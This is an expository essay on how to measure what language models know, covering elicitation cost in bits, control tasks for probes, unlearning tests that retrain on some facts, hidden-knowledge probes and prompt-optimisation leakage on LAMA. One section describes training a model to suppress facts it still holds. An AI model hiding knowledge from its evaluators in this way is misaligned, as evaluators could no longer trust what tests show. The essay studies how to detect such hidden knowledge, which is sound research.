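Converting everything to bits makes the disagreements between the other units easier to handle. Other researchers had compressed the difference between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one to about one bit per parameter, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, that would still come to about 3 × 10⁹ bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' maths training set takes only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stores the data and repeats the training is about a hundred times shorter than one that stores the compressed changes.

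### Three models and three tasks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the experiments on SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, whose developers have published the training data and code as well as the weights. For most measurements they used versions from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were maths problems from GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that can be checked automatically, such as avoiding commas. For each model and task, they varied the method and its settings, and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score.

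Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. For instruction following, the models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores, slightly over 10⁷ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

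Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, subsets of the training data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. A tester who used only adapters would have missed the gains from short prompts, and one who used only prompts would have underestimated how well the models could perform.

The curves are also relevant to the objection that a few examples do not bring performance to its ceiling. Olmo3 32B scored 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did little better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that going substantially higher might take considerably more information, but that does not change how little was needed to reach 78.4%. Another group of critics retrained only a model's output layer, found that this was not enough for GSM8K, and concluded that reasoning requires more than superficial changes. When Vergara-Browne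 and colleagues tested that method on Olmo3 7B, its programs were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives, so its failure was weak evidence about what the model contained.

They then compared pretrained models with randomly initialised ones, which have the same structure but have learned nothing. On GSM8K, the best score they could get from a random version of Olmo3 7B was 1.1%, against 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the training data and scripts could not supply the mathematical ability by themselves. On IFEval, the random version reached 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%. The random version probably scored higher there because even nonsense can satisfy some of the rules, such as avoiding commas.

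Pretraining made high scores possible, but reaching the maximum could still take a very long program. SmolLM3's maths score stopped improving only at about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant, made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed 5 × 10⁶ bits for its best maths score and 2.5 × 10⁷ for its best score on IFEval. The post-trained versions improved little with programs longer than about 10⁴ bits. Their best scores were also higher, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths.

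Post-training may have added knowledge as well as making existing knowledge easier to reach. The post-training data for both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the drop. Post-training also involves a lot of data. For the Olmo3 models, it used 45 billion tokens, about 180 gigabytes. Once that information is in the weights, the definition doesn't count it toward the program's length, so a short program for a post-trained model doesn't show which stage of training supplied the ability.

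The same caution applies to Morris and colleagues' result, because they began with an instruction-tuned model. Their figure of 208 bits also cannot be compared with the 4,358 without adjustment, because it does not include a script.

### Weak points of the bit measure

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. An experiment can show that 4,358 bits are enough, but it can't rule out that 3,000 would also be enough, so every measured length is only an upper bound. Some of the bounds are probably loose. Zip compression shrank the full models by about 20%, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues left it out of their measurements because it took too long. They also tried combining stored examples with a few trained parameters. This produced no clear improvement, and they could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor. The tiny adapters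 that Morris and colleagues trained suggest that the bounds could be improved among the shortest programs, where Vergara-Browne and colleagues found only prompts.

The length of the final program also leaves out the work of finding it, which may be very large. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method called *Progressive RLVR*, in which researchers first train a large "teacher" with no limit on its parameters and then train a small "student" to imitate it. They do this because direct reinforcement learning with very few parameters often gives poor results. The final update can fit into a few kilobytes, even though producing it required a much larger training run. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that TinyLoRA can compress an update to a single number.

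Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave software libraries out of the count because nobody rewrites them for each experiment, but the omission affects both terms in the definition of information. If a library already contained a table of capitals, a one-line program could answer the quiz without any model. C(T_δ) would then be tiny, so even a model that knew every capital would, by this definition, contain almost no information about them.

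Program lengths in two languages can differ by up to a constant, which raises a similar problem. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' proof, this constant is roughly the length of a program in one language that can run programs written in the other. A few thousand bits hardly matter for a program of several gigabytes, but they could be most of the result for one of 4,358 bits.

The script may well account for most of the 4,358-bit program. The scripts for the prompting methods appear to take 3,704 bits, so if the program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took only about 650. The script that runs the model without a prompt takes about 2,950 bits, so going from the unadapted model to 72.2% took roughly 1,400 extra bits. That difference is a better estimate of what the elicitation added than the full length, because both programs need the code that loads and runs the model. It still depends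 on the programming language, so a tester who compares two short programs should at least write both in the same language and report the length of the script separately from that of the data.

Program length also ignores running time. Suppose the task is to find the key to an encrypted message, given a sample of text before and after encryption. A short program can try every possible key, so C(T_δ) is small even if the search would take longer than the age of the universe. By this measure, a model that found the key in a second would contain almost no information about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge the safety of releasing a model's weights, reasoning that a low value means the release does not make an unsafe task easier. That inference would be a serious mistake in this example. To judge safety this way, an evaluator would have to limit the running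 time of both programs.

The right unit depends on what the tester wants to know. If she wants evidence that the answers came from the model, she needs to measure in bits, so that she can compare the information the procedure supplied with the information the answers required. If she wants to know who could elicit a dangerous skill, she should count examples and computation, since those are what a person has to obtain. She also needs to know whether anyone has already done the work. Training a 26-byte update may take tens of thousands of attempts, but once someone publishes it, anyone with the weights can copy it in a moment.

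## Controls that show whether the fact was found or taught

If a short rule generates the answers, counting bits cannot show whether they came from the model. Probes and fine-tuning both use labelled examples, which could teach the rule. When either method produces correct answers, the tester needs an experiment that would have had a different result if the method had taught the model those answers.

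Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a thousand statements labelled true or false, and it then classifies new statements correctly. The model's activations may already separate true statements from false ones, or they may only record which words each statement contains, in which case the probe learned the rest from its labels. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

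### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with this by training a second probe on a task the model could know nothing about. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They probed ELMo, an early language model that turns each word into a list of 1,024 numbers based on both the word and the rest of the sentence.

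The control task assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary. "Love" might get the tag for numerals, and it would then keep that tag in every sentence. Each tag's chance of being drawn matches its frequency in real text, so that guessing is about equally hard in the control task and the real one. ELMo's training could not have prepared it for these arbitrary tags. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag during the probe's own training, so it has to guess for new words.

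They then trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of ELMo's numbers, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference) of 26.0 points. A larger probe with a layer of 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorise the random tags, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

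Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and left real accuracy at 97.2%. This small probe memorised better than the linear one, even though it has about 10,700 weights and the linear one has about 46,000. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how much a probe can learn unaided. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise it.

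The control also affects how a model's layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe may have been more accurate there because it memorized which tags go with which words.

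Simple probes can also miss information. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0%, and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. The hidden-layer probe scored higher on the control, at 93.0%, than on the real task, but some of its advantage on the real task may come from information that the simplest probe could not extract.

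Selectivity tests whether a probe can memorise, so it can miss a probe that learns a rule. For example, many English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, and a probe could learn this from its labels if the activations reflected spelling. The rule would raise the probe's accuracy on real tags but not on random ones, so selectivity would rise. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of something similar in their larger probe, which often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", for plurals. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation itself encodes the property.

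### Whether to limit the probe at all

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the idea that a good probe should be a weak one. If the question is how much information the activations R contain about the tags T, then the quantity to estimate is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who can see the activations and make perfect use of them. A real probe leaves at least that much, so its result gives a lower limit on the information. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their best probe of the language model BERT left 0.23. The activations therefore contained at least about 3.38 bits, by their estimate. A better probe can only raise this lower limit, so they recommend using the best one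 available, however complex.

They then point out that if BERT produces different activations for every sentence, those activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does. BERT computes the activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about the tags. Nor can any information have been lost, since someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The proof does not depend on what BERT learned in training, so the activations of a randomly initialised network would contain just as much information if they were different for every sentence.

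On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the probe found the structure or learned the task. Restricting the probe measures how easy the information is to extract, not whether it is present. Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the random tags as unlike language, because a word keeps the same tag in every context. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

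Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why ease of extraction still matters. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about the tags. But in Turkish, their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, because they had limited data for training the probes to read BERT's activations. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should define ease of extraction properly, but they do not attempt to do so.

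This is more a reason to define knowledge by how hard it is to elicit than an objection to doing so. If it is trivial that the information is present, and the difference lies in how hard it is to extract, the tester has to measure that difficulty.

### Scoring a probe by description length

Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed such a measure a few weeks earlier in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their version of the exchange between Alice and Bob, both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She encodes the labels with a probe, so the measure also counts the bits needed to convey the probe.

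The sender can transmit the labels in two ways. With a variational code, she describes the probe's weights, using less precision for those that matter less, and then sends the labels encoded with the probe's predictions. With an online code, which is prequential coding applied to a probe, she sends the labels in growing batches, starting with 0.1% of them uncompressed, and never has to send the probe itself. If the activations have a clear structure related to the labels, a small probe or a few examples will be enough to capture it, and the total message will be short.

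Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with about 950,000 training labels, which would take over five million bits to send without any learning. The results for a large probe, with the lengths of the variational code, were:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
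| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 bits | 612,000 bits |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense, because a random tag depends only on the word, while the correct tag for "love" also depends on the sentence. But the code for the random tags was about 1.6 times as long as the code for the real ones, because the probe needed much more information to get the random tags right. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. A tester who measures code length therefore has less need to search for a suitably small probe.

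They also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. For parts of speech, the trained first layer gave 97.8% accuracy and a code of 209,000 bits, while the random one gave 95.7% and 273,000 bits. Contrary to expectation, trained weights don't always give the shorter code. On deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the second layer's variational code was slightly shorter with random weights (54,300 bits against 56,800), though its online code was clearly longer.

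Description length measures elicitation cost in bits, counting both the probe and the data it needs. This measure also needs a control, because a result of 85,000 bits is hard to interpret without comparing it to the 470,000 bits for random tags.

### How control tasks have fared

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The model's representations also help, because they make it easier to tell which word is which. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Ranked by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although another test suggested the opposite.

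Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to rule out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

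*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a stricter version that gives each sequence the labels of another sequence. On Parity, a task with two equally likely answers, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%. Because the control probes scored so close to chance, memorisation is unlikely to explain the real result.

### Held-out facts and two comparison models

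A more direct test is to leave some facts out of the procedure and ask about those, as in the quiz on capitals. But held-out questions alone would not have shown that the invented plurals were taught, because the examples could teach the one rule that forms all of them.

To catch this, the tester can run the same procedure on a model that never saw the facts. If that model also gets the held-out plurals right, it learned them from the training. For capitals, she could make up two hundred countries, assign each an invented capital at random, and train on twenty of the pairs. No model should do better than chance on the rest. If one does, something in her materials is revealing the answers.

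The comparison model should differ from the tested model only in lacking the facts. A randomly initialised network lacks them, but it also hasn't been trained on language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a randomly initialised version of Olmo3 7B, so their test leaves open whether their procedure could teach some maths to a model already trained on English.

A failed elicitation also needs a control, because the model may lack the facts or the procedure may be too weak to recover them. The tester should therefore also try the procedure on a model known to contain the facts. For example, she could teach a model the invented capitals, train it to conceal them, and check whether the procedure recovers them.

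### Retraining on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used all three controls to test whether unlearning removes information from a model or only makes it harder to get at. Unlearning is training intended to make a model lose dangerous or private information.

They define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different, because its training text would have been. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

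I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Pimentel and colleagues treat the trained network as fixed, so its activations depend only on the sentence. Here the weights vary with the answer and can contain information about it that is not in the question, so their argument does not make the presence of that information trivial.

To look for that information, Deeb and Roger collected facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They applied unlearning to all of them, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts, written as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on another 157. For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, at strengths that did little damage to the model's other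 knowledge.

Guessing among four options gets 25% right, which inflates the ratio somewhat. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all its knowledge would still have a ratio of about 31%, though that is far below 88%.

Recovering facts that were not in the retraining set is strong evidence that the model already had them, because this evidence does not depend on how much the procedure could teach. The 628 retraining labels carry up to 1,256 bits, and the 157 held-out four-way answers need only 314, so counting bits could not rule out teaching. But if the facts are independent, none of those 1,256 bits are about the held-out answers, and the tester can train for as long as she likes without teaching them. Other researchers had measured how quickly a model relearns the facts it was supposed to lose, but Deeb and Roger point out that nobody has a baseline for how quick relearning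 must be to show that the facts were still there. Their test can show where the answers came from without such a baseline, though the tester still has to measure how hard the answers were to elicit.

For the two comparison models, the researchers invented names and gave each a random birth year. Llama had never seen these birth years, and after the same retraining it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. Some of the excess over 25% may be luck, because they tried six learning rates, checked the held-out score after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best score.

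The model known to contain the facts was harder to make. The researchers froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half until the model got 98% of the birthdays right. Then they froze the first half and trained the second to stop giving those birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy fell to 35%, but the birthdays must still have been in the weights, since putting back the old second half would have restored the correct answers. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

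### What can still go wrong

Facts that look independent may not be. An early version of the birthday set accidentally repeated a few names with different birthdays, which was enough to reverse the conclusion. With the duplicates, retraining appeared to recover the information after unlearning. A reviewer asked about them, and once Deeb and Roger had replaced them, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays after two of the three unlearning methods. Their set of questions about hazardous knowledge also began with near-copies, such as two versions of a question about the same program in a 2014 Jeep. To remove these, they filtered aggressively and kept only 785 of 3,260 questions.

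A model can also work out a held-out answer from related knowledge. Someone who knows a little Spanish history could pick 1975 for Juan Carlos without remembering the date. Only the birthdays could be tested on a model that had never seen the answers, because no version of Llama was trained on everything except facts about Juan Carlos. So some of the 88% may be informed guessing, although chance and the retraining facts cannot explain that result.

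If retraining fails to recover the facts, the model may still contain them. Deeb and Roger expect retraining to miss information when the model hides each fact separately, because undoing one concealment would not undo the others. For the two methods that resisted recovery on birthdays, they suspect that the birthdays were easier to remove than facts from pretraining because fine-tuning had stored them superficially.

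The test also does not work for skills. Two programming problems nearly always have something in common, so training on one set can teach a model to solve the other. For skills, the main control has to be a model that lacks the ability but is otherwise similar, and such a model is hard to find.

### Hidden facts in "Inside-Out"

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to ask whether models know more facts than they express. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring answers ranks the right ones above the wrong ones:

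K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives an average K that exceeds that of every external score by more than a small margin.

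One question asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. A BMW engine also called the B58 easily led the model, Gemma 2 9B, to wrong answers. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probability that the model said yes when asked whether each answer was correct ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

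Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model, used another model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations for a question together with a possible answer, using 2,000 other questions with one right and one wrong answer each.

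The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The difference averaged 40% of the best external score and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the generated answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates.

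The design rules out several ways the probe could have done well without the model knowing the facts. The test questions did not appear in the training set, and for marriages, nobody was both the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question. The design uses relations with many possible answers and leaves out capital cities, because there are only about 200 to guess from. The probe had to rank answers to the same question, so it could not succeed just by detecting questions on which the model was confident. It also did better than the model's own probabilities, so it was not simply picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

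An alternative that is harder to dismiss is that the probe might have learned to prefer names written the way a database writes them. The correct answers in its training set matched the names in the database exactly, while the model generated the wrong ones at a setting that makes unusual outputs more likely. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the test came from the same database. A useful control would add wrong names from the database too, such as the author of another book, and check that the probe ranks them first much less often than the correct ones. Another would give the probe questions about invented books with randomly assigned authors, where it should do no better than chance.

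The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the three external scores had none. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and a better way of asking the model might shrink the gap. For a cost-based definition, the important result is that a linear probe and 2,000 labelled questions were enough, and 1,000 did almost as well.

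### When the tool has knowledge of its own

A linear probe contains no information about Volvo before it is trained. Some newer tools use a second language model, called a verbaliser, to translate the first model's activations into ordinary language. The verbaliser's own training data included text about buses and capitals, so its answers may not come from the model under study.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that verbalisers often answer from their own memory. The activations contain enough information for a verbaliser to reconstruct the original prompt, so it can recover a question about Burkina Faso's capital from the activations of a model that doesn't know the answer, then answer "Ouagadougou" itself. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that activations preserve their input, which is a practical problem when the tool that reads them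 can also answer the question.

In the paper's controlled tests, the verbalisers often reported their own knowledge instead of what the activations of the model under study contained. A verbaliser could therefore attribute to that model a fact that only the verbaliser had learned. Holding facts out of the verbaliser's training for this task would not fix the problem, since it may have learned them in pretraining. The tester needs facts that only the model under study could have learned, such as invented birthdays that she teaches only to that model. She should also teach other invented birthdays only to the verbaliser. Any of these that it reports correctly cannot have come from the model under study.

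## When the procedure is a search for the best prompt

Prompting looks safer than training a probe or fine-tuning because it doesn't change the model's weights. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) also preferred prompting because a prompt, unlike a probe, adds no parameters that could learn the task. They therefore took a model's accuracy with a prompt as a lower bound on what the model knows.

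But if someone picks a prompt because it scored well on a thousand labelled examples, the choice depends on the labels, and the prompt can pass on to the model any patterns those labels share.

### Filling in the blank

The best evidence comes from LAMA, a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Each fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation and left the answer blank, as in "Dante was born in ___". By their definition, a model knows this fact if it ranks "Florence" first for the blank. Later researchers mostly used the part of LAMA drawn from the public database Wikidata, which has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations. Every answer is a single word from a list of about 21,000.

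BERT suits this test because its training task was filling in missing words. The smaller version of BERT got 31.1% right, while always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. Its lead varied widely between relations. It scored 68.0% on the two relations about capitals, where the most common answer would have scored under 2%, but 24.7% on relations that allow several answers per subject, such as "shares a border with", where the most common answer would have scored 22.0%.

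Petroni and colleagues noticed that some other templates did better than theirs, so they described their results as a lower bound. Other researchers then tried to raise that bound.

### From 31.1% to 48.6%

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected about forty candidate prompts for each relation. They took some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both a subject and its answer, and made others by translating a prompt into German and back. They chose among them by accuracy on a separate set of Wikidata facts. The best single prompts raised BERT's score to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many raised it to 39.6%. Small changes in wording could have large effects, and replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the prompt about sporting positions added 23.2 points on that relation.

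They also counted how often at least one candidate prompt gave the right answer, which was up to 52.6% of the time. They treated this as the most their prompts could achieve, but it would be a poor estimate of what BERT knows, because picking one of forty prompts separately for each fact can supply more than five bits about the answer. This is the same problem as with "Answer yes" and "Answer no".

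Shin and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the wording of their prompts, which consist of the subject, a few tokens and a blank. At each step, the algorithm estimates which replacements for one token would most increase the probability of the correct answers, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. The resulting prompts rarely read like English. The one for citizenship includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Shin and colleagues reported a score of 43.3%, though a later group measured 42.2% with the released prompts.

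Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. BERT converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the prompt's vectors directly by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. It reached 48.6% when it started from the hand-written prompts. A prompt of five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation, so the method is close to fine-tuning, except that it trains part of the input instead of the weights.

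### Optimising prompts for a model that knows nothing

Zhong and colleagues then asked whether BERT contained 6.4 percentage points more of the facts than AutoPrompt had found. Earlier work had assumed that a search could not leak answers if the facts used in the search did not overlap with those in the test, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, does not help anyone work out where John Donne was born.

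But facts about the same relation do share patterns. To show this, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple classifiers to the training facts, without any language model. One always gave the most common training answer and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other also learned which words in a name go with which answers, and scored 24.6%. It got 62.0% of manufacturers right, helped by product names that include the manufacturer, such as BMW M Coupe. It also apparently learned that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

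Next they optimised prompts for a network with BERT's structure but random weights, so its correct answers could come only from the prompt search. With OptiPrompt, the network got 72.3% of continents right by answering "Antarctica" and 60.1% of native languages right by answering "French". It averaged about 17% over the 41 relations. Almost all of this came from giving the most common answer, but for languages spoken, the prompt led the network to answer "English" for some people and "French" for others.

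AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, but on the pretrained BERT it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for offices held, which contains the words "voting", "municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had filtered out prompts containing proper nouns or correct answers, but the filter allowed related words such as "consecrated". That word can suggest "bishop" only to a model that has learned some English, so a random network is too weak a control to detect this kind of teaching.

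Zhong and colleagues' other control randomises only BERT's word vectors and keeps the rest of its pretrained weights. OptiPrompt's average was higher with this control, about 20%, and its score on the relation "member of" rose from 2.2% to 45.8%. The most common answer accounts for only 2.2 points of that score, so the prompt must have helped the network exploit something in the names.

They then used classifiers and controls to divide LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts. A fact is easy if any of three systems fitted to the training facts gets it right: the classifier that uses names, a fine-tuned random network, or a fine-tuned BERT with random word vectors. This makes 10,546 facts easy and 23,493 hard.

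| Prompt | All facts | Capitals | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 34.1% | 65.0% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 58.0% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 59.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it elicited something BERT already had. For capitals, no answer is common enough to be worth guessing, and all the optimised prompts did worse than the hand-written ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that a search has trouble finding them.

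The division is only approximate. BERT may well know that BMW makes the BMW E9, even though a classifier can guess it from the name. Some hard facts may also follow patterns that all three systems missed. For example, OptiPrompt correctly placed the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup's work in Oslo, while AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen and the hand-written prompt gave London. BERT may have known this or guessed it from his surname.

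### If 40% of the answers are the same word

Suppose a test asks for the positions of 1,000 footballers, of whom 400 are midfielders and 150 play in each of four other positions. A prompt that makes the model answer "midfielder" every time scores 40%, even if the model has never heard of any of the players. If the model knows a share k of the positions and answers "midfielder" for everyone else, then, provided it knows midfielders no better than the others,

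score = k + (1 − k) × 0.4.

A score of 50% would therefore mean that it knows only one position in six.

Testing the prompt on players the search never used rules out that the prompt encodes individual players' positions, but it won't reveal the problem by itself, because about 40% of the new players will also be midfielders. The tester should also balance the held-out players, with 200 in each position. Always answering "midfielder" then scores 20%, and the model that scored 50% drops to about 33%. She could also test only players whose positions never appeared in the search, where a prompt that always makes the model answer with a word from the search gets nothing right.

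LAMA contains a very similar real case, a set of questions about the positions of 952 athletes. The answer to 41.7% of them is "midfielder". AutoPrompt's prompt also scored 41.7%, getting all 397 easy facts right and all 555 hard ones wrong. OptiPrompt scored 41.7% on the random network and 44.0% on the pretrained BERT. By the same formula, this means that BERT knew about 4% of the positions.

The hand-written prompt's score of 0.5% may understate what BERT knew. The template was "plays in ___ position", and for the footballer Patrick Oboya the larger version of BERT ranked "centre" first and "midfielder" third. By contrast, the optimised prompt scored well while drawing on almost no knowledge.

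Jiang and colleagues recognized that unbalanced answers could distort the results, so they also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the scores. This way, "midfielder" counted no more than any other position. On this measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2%. The best new single prompts no longer improved on the hand-written ones for the smaller BERT, which scored 22.8% with both. Combining prompts still raised its score to 26.6%, and the larger BERT gained a little even from single prompts, so at least part of the improvement seems to be real.

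### Answers that hardly depend on the subject

Unbalanced answers can raise the accuracy of even a prompt that nobody optimised. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation appears equally often. With the hand-written prompts, the larger BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the balanced test. On the balanced test, the model's five most frequent predictions for each relation covered 52% of the questions on average, although the five most common correct answers covered under 8%.

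They also removed the subjects and asked BERT to complete "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the answers it favoured without a subject correlated strongly (above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match) with those it gave with one. They call this guided guessing, where the prompt suggests a range of answers and the subject only moderately influences which one the model picks.

The prompts that scored best on LAMA were also those for which the model's mix of answers, when the subject was left out, came closest to the mix of answers in LAMA itself. For example, the template "x used to work in y" found 11.0% of work locations, while "x was born in y", which is about birthplace, found 40.3%.

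Cao and colleagues probably overstate their case when they conclude that searches for better prompts had mainly fitted the dataset. The hand-written template for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored 0%, largely because it leads BERT to answer "Danish" when the test only accepts "Denmark". "x returned to y" scored 43.6%. Some of that gain must come from getting BERT to name a country, which also brings its answers closer to the dataset's. The balanced test also gives more weight to obscure answers, and BERT may know less about obscure places, so guessing need not explain all of the drop in its score.

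### What different prompts tell a model

As long as nobody chose it for its score, a prompt such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___" only states the task.

Examples supply more information. Cao and colleagues put ten before each question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", and made sure that none contained the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. Among answers of the same type, such as cities, BERT ranked the correct one higher than before for 33% of the questions, lower for 31% and the same for the rest. The examples had mostly shown BERT what type of answer to give, without helping it choose the right one. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) gives examples with no description of the task. Examples like these are fairly safe for elicitation, but if 40% of them had the same answer, they could also reveal which answer was common.

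Some prompts contain the answer. When Cao and colleagues added a paragraph from a retrieved document to the prompt, BERT's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.1% on questions whose paragraph contained the answer, and fell slightly on the others. When they deleted the answer from the paragraphs, overall accuracy was still 35.7%, compared with 30.4% without any paragraph, and most of the gain came from cases where BERT could predict the deleted word from the surrounding text. Checking that the answer doesn't appear in the prompt is therefore not enough to rule out a leak.

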